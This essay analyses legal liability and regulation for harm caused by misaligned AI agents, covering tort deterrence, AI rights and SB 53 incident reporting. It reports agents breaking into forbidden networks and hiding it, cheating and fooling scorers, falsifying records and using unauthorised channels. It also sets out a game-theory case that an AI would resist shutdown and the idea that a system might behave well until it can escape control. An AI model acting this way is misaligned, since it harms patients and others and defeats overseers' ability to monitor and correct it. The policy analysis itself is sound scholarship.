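Jordi Weinstock and Jonathan Zittrain, who teach law at Harvard, and Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at the university's Berkman Klein Center, have developed the comparison with dogs into a "canine agentic framework". In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that the three sort AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are.

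A Pomeranian does little harm and has a clear owner, like Air Canada's chatbot. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled. A pit bull also has an owner but is dangerous, like military AI or a system that helps prioritize emergency patients. A fox does little harm and has no owner, like Weinstock's example of an agent that spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code. A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, like an agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet when nobody can be found to answer for it.

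Weinstock acknowledges that many people doubt an AI agent can have no owner, since somebody must have started it. He expects such agents, which he compares to wolves, to appear when thousands of agents delegate work to one another and nobody can trace an action back to a person. He compares agents to stray dogs if someone started them years ago and forgot about them.

The framework is useful for deciding whom to sue, but "domesticated" combines whether somebody answers for the system with whether that person can control it. Farrar describes the July attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. The agents were out of control, but they had an owner, OpenAI, which identified itself within days of realising what had happened. The hospital model also has a known developer and a known deployer, and neither could control it. A framework with separate categories for unowned and uncontrolled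 systems would fit misalignment better.

Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry an identifier for its owner, like the collar on a dog. This would help victims of careless or forgotten agents find someone to sue. It would help less against agents like those in July, which used stolen credentials and could presumably steal identifiers too. He also wants to give wolves a way to become domesticated, perhaps through a legal form similar to incorporation, so that they could appear in court themselves.

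### Suing or punishing the machine

European legislators considered giving robots a legal status before chatbots became common. The European Parliament passed *Civil law rules on robotics* in February 2017 by 451 votes to 138. According to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, the resolution asked the European Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". An earlier committee report, quoted in The Irish Times' *Web Log*, proposed making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The final version dropped the mention of rights and proposed making electronic persons responsible for repairing any damage they caused.

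In a 2018 open letter to the Commission, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. They also argued that a company is a poor model for a robot, because people always represent and direct a company. Their first point is much weaker now that AI agents plan and carry out break-ins nobody asked for, but the second is still a good one. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

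Electronic personality could easily shield a developer from liability. A robot owns only what somebody gives it, so a company could give each robot €10,000 and leave victims unable to recover losses above that amount. Compulsory insurance would solve this if the cover were large enough, but legislators could require developers to buy the same insurance without making robots legal persons. Losing the €10,000 also would not deter a robot that had no use for money.

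In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider convicting the AI system itself. They argue that the idea deserves serious consideration because a conviction would publicly condemn what happened, which might satisfy some victims who can find no human culprit. Destroying a valuable system would also give its developer and owner a reason to make the next one safer. But Abbott and Sarch conclude that legislators could get most of these benefits with fewer drawbacks by changing the criminal and civil law that applies to people.

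The deterrence they describe works mainly on people, and it might be weak because developers routinely retire old models anyway. Putting the hospital model on trial might even help its developer, which could present itself as another of the model's victims.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why threatening an AI may not work. They consider future systems that are about as capable as humans, plan far ahead and pursue goals that people don't share. The company that owns such a system will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will want to prevent this. The paper models this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

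| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AI and the humans each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. A court can't change this by threatening the AI with deletion, because the AI already expects to lose everything if the humans get their way.

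Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. An AI could then sell its work for computing power to use as it liked. If, to use invented figures, years of trade were worth 6,000 to each side and attacking a peaceful side were worth 5,000, an AI that expected humans to keep the peace would lose by attacking. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so the danger would remain. But Salib and Goldstein argue that granting these rights early would be a credible sign that humans mean to cooperate.

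If an AI could own property and make contracts, courts could penalize it with fines or ban it from some kinds of business, much as they disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would base some penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation may not have hurt anyone yet.

Some evidence indicates that penalties can influence today's models. Claude Opus 5 considered ignoring refund e-mails in the vending simulation partly because it saw no clear penalty, which suggests a penalty might have mattered. The instructions that reduced cheating overall in Kouremetis's tests included a threat of automatic failure, but they also listed the forbidden behaviors, and the list may have had more effect than the threat.

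A sanction would be harder to design for the hospital model, whose goal was zero open fault reports. A fine would deter it only if money helped it reduce that number. A ban from hospital computers might be a stronger deterrent, but only if the model expected to be caught. The model left the break-in out of its summary, and a harsher penalty could give it more reason to hide what it did. It is also unclear what effect a penalty against one copy would have on the thousands of others.

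Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with little loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. They recognise that an AI could use its earnings to become that powerful, so they would forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight. They welcome new laws to hold people accountable and don't mean to excuse developers. Still, a developer whose AI had its own bank account could argue that victims should sue the AI. A legislature that adopted the proposal would need to make the developer pay whatever the AI can't.

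### Agents designed to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. They reason that an agent that can understand a law and act on it should have to obey it. A knife can't be at fault for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

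They propose requiring developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a user tells them to, instead of relying on sanctions to make the agents comply. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. They compare it to the "bad man" who, in an 1897 lecture by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, cares about the law only because of what will happen if he breaks it. Opus 5's reasoning about refunds was a small example of this attitude.

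Corporate law is a precedent for requiring AI agents to be built to obey the law. Besides fining companies for offenses, the law lets them form only for lawful purposes, requires their directors to watch for lawbreaking, and allows courts to dissolve them if they keep offending. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it for high-stakes work, especially in government.

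They are particularly worried about government because officials who use AI could leave victims with nobody to sue. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually cover the damages. But an AI warden isn't a person the prisoner can sue. The state itself may be immune, and the staff withheld the medicine because the AI system deceived them.

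For private companies, the proposal would make developers and users responsible for ensuring that their agents obey the law. It is not meant to protect them, and could even make them easier to sue. If the hospital model had a legal duty not to break into networks, its break-in would itself be a legal wrong, and a court could hold an employer vicariously liable for it without treating the model as human.

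Nobody knows how to build a law-abiding agent reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that even a developer who wants one may not get one. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent might appear to obey the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. The careful developer had already told its model to stay out of the supplier's machines, and the model had passed every test. A regulator who demanded real proof that the model would obey the law would have had to keep it out of hospitals altogether.

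## What liability after the fact can and cannot deter

A regulator can keep a model out of hospitals before anyone gets hurt, but a court usually awards damages only afterwards. Lawsuits therefore prevent harm mainly by making developers afraid of the next one. For that fear to change what a developer does, four things have to be true:

1. Somebody notices the harm and traces it to the developer.
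2. The developer can still pay, and a court can still make it pay.
3. The developer expects this in advance.
4. The developer knows of something it could do differently.

All four conditions roughly held for Air Canada and its chatbot. The passenger knew what the chatbot had told him and whose chatbot it was, the airline could easily afford C$650, and any airline that read the ruling could see the risk and the remedy. The conditions are much less likely to hold when a system hides what it does or could cause a very large disaster.

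### Harm that nobody traces

Suppose a developer's agents do $10 million of harm a year, but victims trace only half of it to the developer. Even if the developer loses every case, it pays only $5 million, so it has too little reason to be careful. A court could double the damages to make up for the untraced harm, but it would have to know how much there was.

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were behind the July attack on Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face is a technology company and had detected the intrusion itself. Other victims will probably have more trouble tracing the harm. In the careful-developer case, the supplier's staff might find the machine off in the morning, restart it and suspect a power cut. Before the patients could sue, someone would have to connect their missing medicines with an AI agent at a different hospital, and that agent's summary leaves out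 the break-in.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September that misaligned agents may learn to "conceal their goals and actions to avoid being caught or shut down", LaCasse reports. A model that hides its misbehavior well would cost its developer less in court than one that hides it badly. Even a developer that doesn't want such a model may spend its safety budget on preventing the kinds of misbehavior that get it sued.

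Because victims must prove causation, a developer can also face less liability for releasing a model in a riskier way. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs its model on its own servers, where it can log what the model does, with one that publishes the weights for anyone to download. If somebody uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. He argues that negligence law at least gives the developer a reason to hesitate before publishing the weights, since a court might find that careless.

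### Harm that nobody can pay for

Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 behaves as if the damages were only $30,000.

Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is one twentieth of the expected harm.

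Suppose a precaution would halve the risk. Society should be willing to pay up to $5 billion for it. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer 0.5% of $50 billion, so the developer won't pay more than $250 million.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes all of the developer's $500 million expected loss, instead of half.

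| Cost of the precaution | Worth it for society? | Does the developer take it under strict liability? | Under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $400 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | No | No |

Ramakrishnan uses this difference as an argument for negligence. He says a company's lawyers can tell its managers that thorough testing may protect the company from insolvency, but could not say this under strict liability. The claim about strict liability goes a little too far, since testing can also protect the company by preventing the disaster. One of his examples shows how little negligence may achieve. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe, and a $200 million safety program would cut the risk to 0.1%. On average, the program would spare other people $3.8 billion. But the developer's expected loss without precautions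 is only $100 million, so it would save money by skipping the program, even if a court were certain to call this negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the program. His numbers better support this for the $50 million program in the same example, which cuts the risk to 0.5%, provided a court accepted it as reasonable care.

Weil points out that no one can bring a lawsuit over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still stop the courts from working. He writes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. People disagree about how likely such catastrophes are, but even quite unlikely ones could account for most of the expected harm. For example, a 1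 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion.

Liability can even make a company less careful after a disaster. Suppose the $50 billion developer has just caused $200 billion of harm and is waiting for the trial. It will probably lose everything, so a second disaster would cost it little more, while releasing a powerful new model with little testing might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and considers it especially dangerous because developers are already racing one another. He thinks negligence liability may weaken the temptation, since the company still has some chance of winning its case and a jury might hold further recklessness against it.

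### What developers expect and what they can change

A developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If a developer with $50 billion to lose believes that the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, it expects to lose $500,000, and it will refuse a $1 million precaution. If the true chance is one in 100, its expected loss is $500 million. Developers that underestimate the danger are also the most willing to build dangerous systems, so damages probably have the least effect on those that most need deterring.

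The law is also hard to predict. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security says nobody has settled whether developers have a legal duty to keep their models from doing harm, or whether users share the blame for what they ask a model to do. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. This uncertainty can weaken deterrence if a company in a hurry assumes it will win in court, but a cautious company may respond by doing more than the law requires.

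Bad publicity can deter a company even when damages don't. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the money they lose. This fear could help deter large AI companies, whose business customers want agents they can trust. But it still depends on somebody tracing the harm, and a company that has already gone bankrupt has no reason to protect its reputation.

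The hospital group in the warned-deployer case knew exactly what to change, so the prospect of paying $10 million in damages might well have persuaded it to spend a week of staff time on it. The careful developer knew of no test or safeguard that it had left out. The threat of damages could still persuade it to wait, run fewer agents or pay for research, and strict liability encourages all three more than negligence does. But the developer could not learn from the threat which part of the training had gone wrong.

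### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of disasters that nobody could pay for when a smaller accident reveals that risk. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. Nobody at the drug company or the developer wanted this. The patients can sue and the defendants can pay, but Weil thinks ordinary damages are too low, because a system that deceives people for a clinical trial might do something much worse if it had the opportunity. He would therefore have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

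The aim, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If *n* warning shots occur for every catastrophe that costs *H*, and each one leads to a successful lawsuit, each award has to include

*H* / *n*

in punitive damages. With a $1 trillion catastrophe and 1,000 warning shots, this comes to $1 billion each, which the $50 billion developer could pay. With only ten warning shots it comes to $100 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. The method works for this developer only if there are at least 20 warning shots for every catastrophe.

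Nobody knows how many warning shots to expect, and the most dangerous systems may produce few. Weil acknowledges that a system that understood its situation well might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Its developer would get no warning shots and pay no punitive damages. If warning shots are unlikely, he writes, governments may need to consider approving models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

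The proposal could also encourage developers to prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a developer trains its model never to lie to patients, because patients sue. The model might stop lying to patients but still deceive its developer about more important things. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a problem. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the risk of the accident is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate how closely an accident was linked to a catastrophe that has not happened.

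Existing law makes such awards difficult. Ramakrishnan quotes the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, under which punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, meaning an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In the careful-developer case, the break-in looks like a warning shot, since the model disobeyed an explicit instruction and left this out of its summary. But the developer wasn't recklessly indifferent, so it would owe no punitive damages. A jury might be more willing to punish OpenAI for resuming its evaluations in July after agents had taken over an internal service.

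The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the patients' injuries came to $10 million, punitive damages would normally have to be less than $100 million, a tenth of what the formula requires even with 1,000 warning shots. The Court has sometimes allowed more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. That reason resembles Weil's. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everybody at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Congress could perhaps use a fine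 instead, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Insurance, taxes and other people's money

A law could require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose the $50 billion developer had to buy $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and its insurer could see whether it had taken the precaution that halves the risk. The precaution would then lower a fair premium by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, and reduce the developer's own expected loss by another $250 million. Even under strict liability, the developer would now pay $400 million for the precaution. It still wouldn't pay $1 billion, because the insurance covers only a tenth of the disaster.

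Companies have little reason to voluntarily buy insurance for liabilities larger than their assets. Shavell observes that if a person with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses the person would never have had to pay.

Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't see how careful its customer is. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The utility would risk losing everything in an accident if it were uninsured, but once covered it might cut back on inspections and training that the insurer can't check. In the extreme case, where insurance covers the whole loss and the premium never changes, the model predicts the company will take no care at all. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't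 observe care, the law may do better to require a minimum level of assets, although this keeps out small companies whose activities would be worth the risk.

An insurer could ask whether an AI developer monitors its agents and lets outsiders test them, and it could charge more for a model that cheats in half its runs than for one that rarely cheats. But it couldn't charge more for a hidden aim that no test reveals, so a careful developer whose model had such an aim would still get a fairly low premium. If the insurer charged for each agent, this developer would still have a reason to run fewer of them.

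Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk. A regulator would first have to estimate how much harm each system could do, and Weil acknowledges that this probably requires better tests.

Some insurers are moving away from covering harm caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued clauses that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy from January 2026 to exclude injuries arising from generative AI. If the hospital group's policy had such a clause, the patients could win against the group and collect nothing from its insurer. But if an insurer couldn't have checked a business's precautions anyway, losing cover may make the business more careful, because more of its own money is at stake.

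The government could also collect the money before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes a factory with $100,000 that runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of harm. The factory could never pay for the harm, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. Similarly, the $50 billion developer could pay a $10 billion tax for its 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Unlike damages, a tax works even if the disaster would leave nobody to sue. However, the government would have to know that the risk was 1%, and a developer taxed on its risk would have a strong incentive to argue that it was 0.01%.

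Shavell also discusses making third parties liable if they have money and some control over the injurer. Many AI developers depend on much larger companies for computing power and investment. If those companies had to pay damages that a developer couldn't, they would have good reason to ask about the developer's safety tests before renting it more computing power. But they might also demand more inspection than the risk justifies, or stop funding small developers.

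### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that when a developer tests a model for dangers, the report may help victims prove both that the model can cause a certain kind of harm and that the developer knew this. Such knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages as well as compensation. The developer can also use the report to show that it was careful, but only if it acted on what it found. A narrowly self-interested developer may therefore prefer not to run the test.

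Lawyers know this pattern from cases about toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more worrying for AI, because society depends on developers to discover what their models might do. He also argues that regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of cars and chemicals, while AI developers face no comparable regime. That is somewhat overstated, since he notes that California and New York now require large developers to have safety plans and report incidents.

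The companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't entirely fit the warning. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts for incidents and published what it found, and OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' messages. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that self-interest doesn't explain everything AI companies do, but he thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. OpenAI now faces a civil suit over its agents' conduct, and the next company that finds embarrassing incidents in its logs will presumably consider that suit before publishing them.

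Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer knew of the danger, but evidence that it knew could still increase the damages, because juries tend to award more for pain and suffering, and can add punitive damages, when a company looks guilty. The developer would also gain more by keeping victims from proving causation, since they would have to prove little else. Weil's proposal could further discourage developers from estimating risks, because if a developer's own researchers estimated a 1% chance of catastrophe, a victim's lawyer could use that figure to calculate the punitive damages.

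Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislators could penalize developers for not looking for risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired credible outsiders to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them. The developer could also face extra penalties if it had left out a safeguard that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. These rules would make a careless developer look harder, but they wouldn't affect a careful developer that had already done all of this. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law could fully remove the temptation not to look.

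### Lawsuits instead of new rules

As of autumn 2026, President Trump has rejected new AI safeguards, as have Treasury Secretary Bessent and the former AI czar Sacks, but Eastland reports that Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand.

Economics offers some support for this position. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points. The first two below favor liability for AI, and the others favor rules:

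- **Knowledge.** Developers understand their models better than officials do. An official may demand a useless test and overlook a necessary one, whereas a company that pays for harm can choose its own precautions.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, but a regulator has to supervise companies that never hurt anyone.
- **Ability to pay.** Damages deter too little when the harm could exceed what a developer owns.
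- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Damages also deter too little when victims can't trace the harm, or when it is too small to be worth suing over, like the car buyer's $4,000.

Shavell concludes that liability is suited to typical accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. An AI agent can cause both kinds of harm. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he finds that using liability and rules together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. For example, a rule could require every developer to monitor its agents, and the threat of damages could encourage developers to do more.

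Weil agrees with Bessent that liability should come first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues against treating it as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives, which is how Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described it. But he doesn't share the administration's faith in existing law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two shortcomings in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are rarely available. Bessent's argument would be stronger if the administration supported changing either one.

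The administration also wants information sooner than lawsuits provide it. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences for those that delay. For the reasons Ramakrishnan gives, the fear of lawsuits alone might not lead companies to disclose incidents before a victim sues.

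In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules for AI might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. Witnesses at the September Senate hearing made more specific suggestions. Hobbhahn wanted qualified outsiders to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research.

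Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly because nobody knows whether misaligned systems will cause small, visible harms before they cause great ones. If they usually will, courts can make developers pay more for each accident, which gives them a reason to prevent the next one. Otherwise, the government has to look for the danger before anyone is harmed.

Rules made in advance wouldn't have solved the careful developer's problem either. The model would have passed every known test a regulator could have demanded. The regulator could have blocked the release until somebody invented a better test, but the other hospitals would then have gone without a useful system. Regulation's main advantage over liability would have come after the first break-in. With an incident report and the power to act on it, a regulator could have had the model switched off elsewhere within days, while the patients' lawsuit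 might take years to reach a verdict.

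## Whether accountability regimes presuppose human negligence

Switching the model off at other hospitals would protect their patients, but it wouldn't explain why the model had broken into the supplier's network. A critic could say this is typical, because the law on AI harm is mostly about what people did wrong and rarely about what the system was trying to do. As an argument, the charge goes like this:

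1. When an AI system does harm, courts and regulators look for a human decision behind it.
2. They treat that decision as a lapse that somebody could have avoided.
3. A misaligned system can do harm without any such lapse.
4. So the law misdescribes the problem and leaves its cause alone.

### Rules that need no lapse

Lawyers largely agree that legal responsibility for what an AI system does falls on people. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) predicted that responsibility would stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, even when the systems act autonomously. This is partly because a model has no money to pay anyone. HSF Kramer describe a partial exception in British and EU data protection law, under which a company may have to notify the regulator of a personal data breach even if it was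 accidental, and whether or not the attacker was human. But the regulator then examines the company's security, which includes the decisions people made about it.

The law does not always require a finding of negligence. In the table, "no" in the last column means that a court or regulator can reach a decision without determining whether anyone was negligent.

| Regime | Needs human fault? | Asks what the system was pursuing? |
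|---|---|---|
| Hacking and fraud offences | Yes, usually a guilty mind | No |
| Negligence | Yes | No |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Yes | No |
| US design defect | In most states, something close to it | No |
| US manufacturing defect | No | No |
| Revised EU product liability | No | No |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | No | No |
| Vicarious liability | Not on the employer's part | Partly, to decide whether the act was part of the job |
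| Incident reporting in California and New York | Not for a report, but a penalty requires a failure to comply | Only whether it escaped control or deceived its developer |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No | Partly, through an analysis of causes |

The criticism that accountability regimes presuppose human negligence applies more to American law than to European law, because Americans injured by AI mostly have to rely on negligence claims, while the EU's revised product liability rules don't require anyone to have been negligent.

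The last column gives the critic more support. Vicarious liability is the only liability rule in the table that depends on what the agent was trying to do, and the agent's aim matters there only in deciding whether the employer pays.

### Harm without a lapse

The careful-developer case is meant to show that serious harm is possible without a lapse. Building the model and running it in a hospital were human choices, and nobody would have been hurt without them, but a choice isn't necessarily a lapse. Nobody could drown in a city's swimming pool if the city hadn't opened it, yet the city isn't careless just because it opened the pool. The careful developer's release of the model probably wasn't careless either.

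It can be hard to tell a lapse from bad luck. When OpenAI investigated the July attack, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that the training had reinforced them. People had designed that training, so there was a human choice behind the cheating. But OpenAI spotted the trend by rechecking old records with a monitor it had improved after the attack. A court could too easily decide that the company should have noticed at the time. It would be fairer to judge OpenAI by what the monitors it had then were showing.

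A misaligned system could plausibly do harm without any human lapse, but few, if any, of the incidents known so far happened that way. In most of them, people had switched off a safeguard, misconfigured a test or missed a warning.

### Paying without asking why

A rule can change what people do without describing the cause of the harm. A dairy that has to compensate everyone its milk makes ill has a reason to find out what is wrong with the milk. It would have had the same reason before anyone knew that bacteria cause disease, although it would have had less idea where to look. Strict liability similarly gives an AI developer a reason to find out why its system caused harm, even though the developer may have little idea where to look.

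The law therefore sometimes provides a reason to look for the cause of unintended AI behavior, although a developer that wins a negligence case has little legal reason to do so.

A narrower version of the charge is harder to answer. An inquiry that ends once it has found somebody to pay may never examine why the system acted as it did. Strict liability can make this more likely, because the patients would have to show only that the model had injured them, and the developer could settle quickly. In a negligence case, their lawyers would at least go through the developer's test records. A developer that settled would still have a reason to look for the cause, but it could keep its findings private.

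A real lapse can end an inquiry especially quickly. In the warned-deployer case, investigators would find the developer's letter in the hospital group's files and have all they needed to blame the group, correctly. But the model would still be pursuing zero open fault reports everywhere else. If a hospital cut off the model's network access, the model might start deleting the reports instead.

The July attack also involved lapses, and a court could reasonably look no further than the missing monitoring. OpenAI looked beyond the lapses and identified four patterns in its models' behavior: cheating to get higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating through unauthorised channels, and adopting one another's goals. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. OpenAI believes the unauthorised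 communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together.

These findings point to different remedies. Better monitoring would probably have stopped the attack, but the agents would still have been inclined to cheat when they got stuck. A developer that knows this can also train its models to report that a task is impossible, as OpenAI has since said it is doing.

Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's account of the training, because their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the claims in the company's own report. They could therefore study what the agents were trying to do in July, but not where those tendencies came from. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, according to Mission Local.

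In aviation, finding the cause of a crash is separate from deciding who pays for it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes to prevent more of them, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. An airline can pay the victims' families without ending the investigation.

### Loss of control and deception in California and New York

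Some newer AI laws require developers to report incidents whether or not anyone has sued. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an incident qualifies if it involves one of the following:

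- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

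SB 53's items on loss of control and deception are unusual in law because they depend on what the system did, not on whether anyone was careless. They don't help victims get compensation, though. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

The careful developer would probably have to file a report. The Act doesn't define loss of control, but the term plausibly covers a model that breaks into a forbidden network and injures patients. The item on deception wouldn't apply, because it covers only deceiving the developer, and the model hid the break-in from the hospital group. If no patients had been injured, the developer would probably have had nothing to report. The used-car agent's lie isn't reportable either.

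The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report would have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. It could be a few sentences long, and the developer would never have to explain the cause. Amending the report after learning more would be optional.

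The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the Act doesn't expressly let it order an investigation. The other hospitals might not hear about the danger, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on human failures. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for failing to report an incident or to follow its own published safety framework, but not for a model escaping control. A developer that promised in its framework to find the cause of every incident would have to keep that promise, which gives developers a good reason not to make it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of failing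 to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

The July attack was the law's first big test. According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why it might not. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require physical harm or enormous damage, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could have applied. In July it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

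The evidence released in August didn't settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but in the cases they saw, the agents were reasoning about how to fool the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either that fooling OpenAI's scorer deceives OpenAI, or that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. It would also remain unclear whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

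Arnold and Llerena object that under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to file a report until it has worked out whether its model was deceptive and what that means for the risk of catastrophe, although reporting is meant to help people find out such things. Even then, the developer can leave most of its findings out of the report. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected or dangerous behavior even if nobody was hurt, and would give officials the power to investigate.

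The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) consider the law a critical first step towards better evidence about AI risks, but think California also needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

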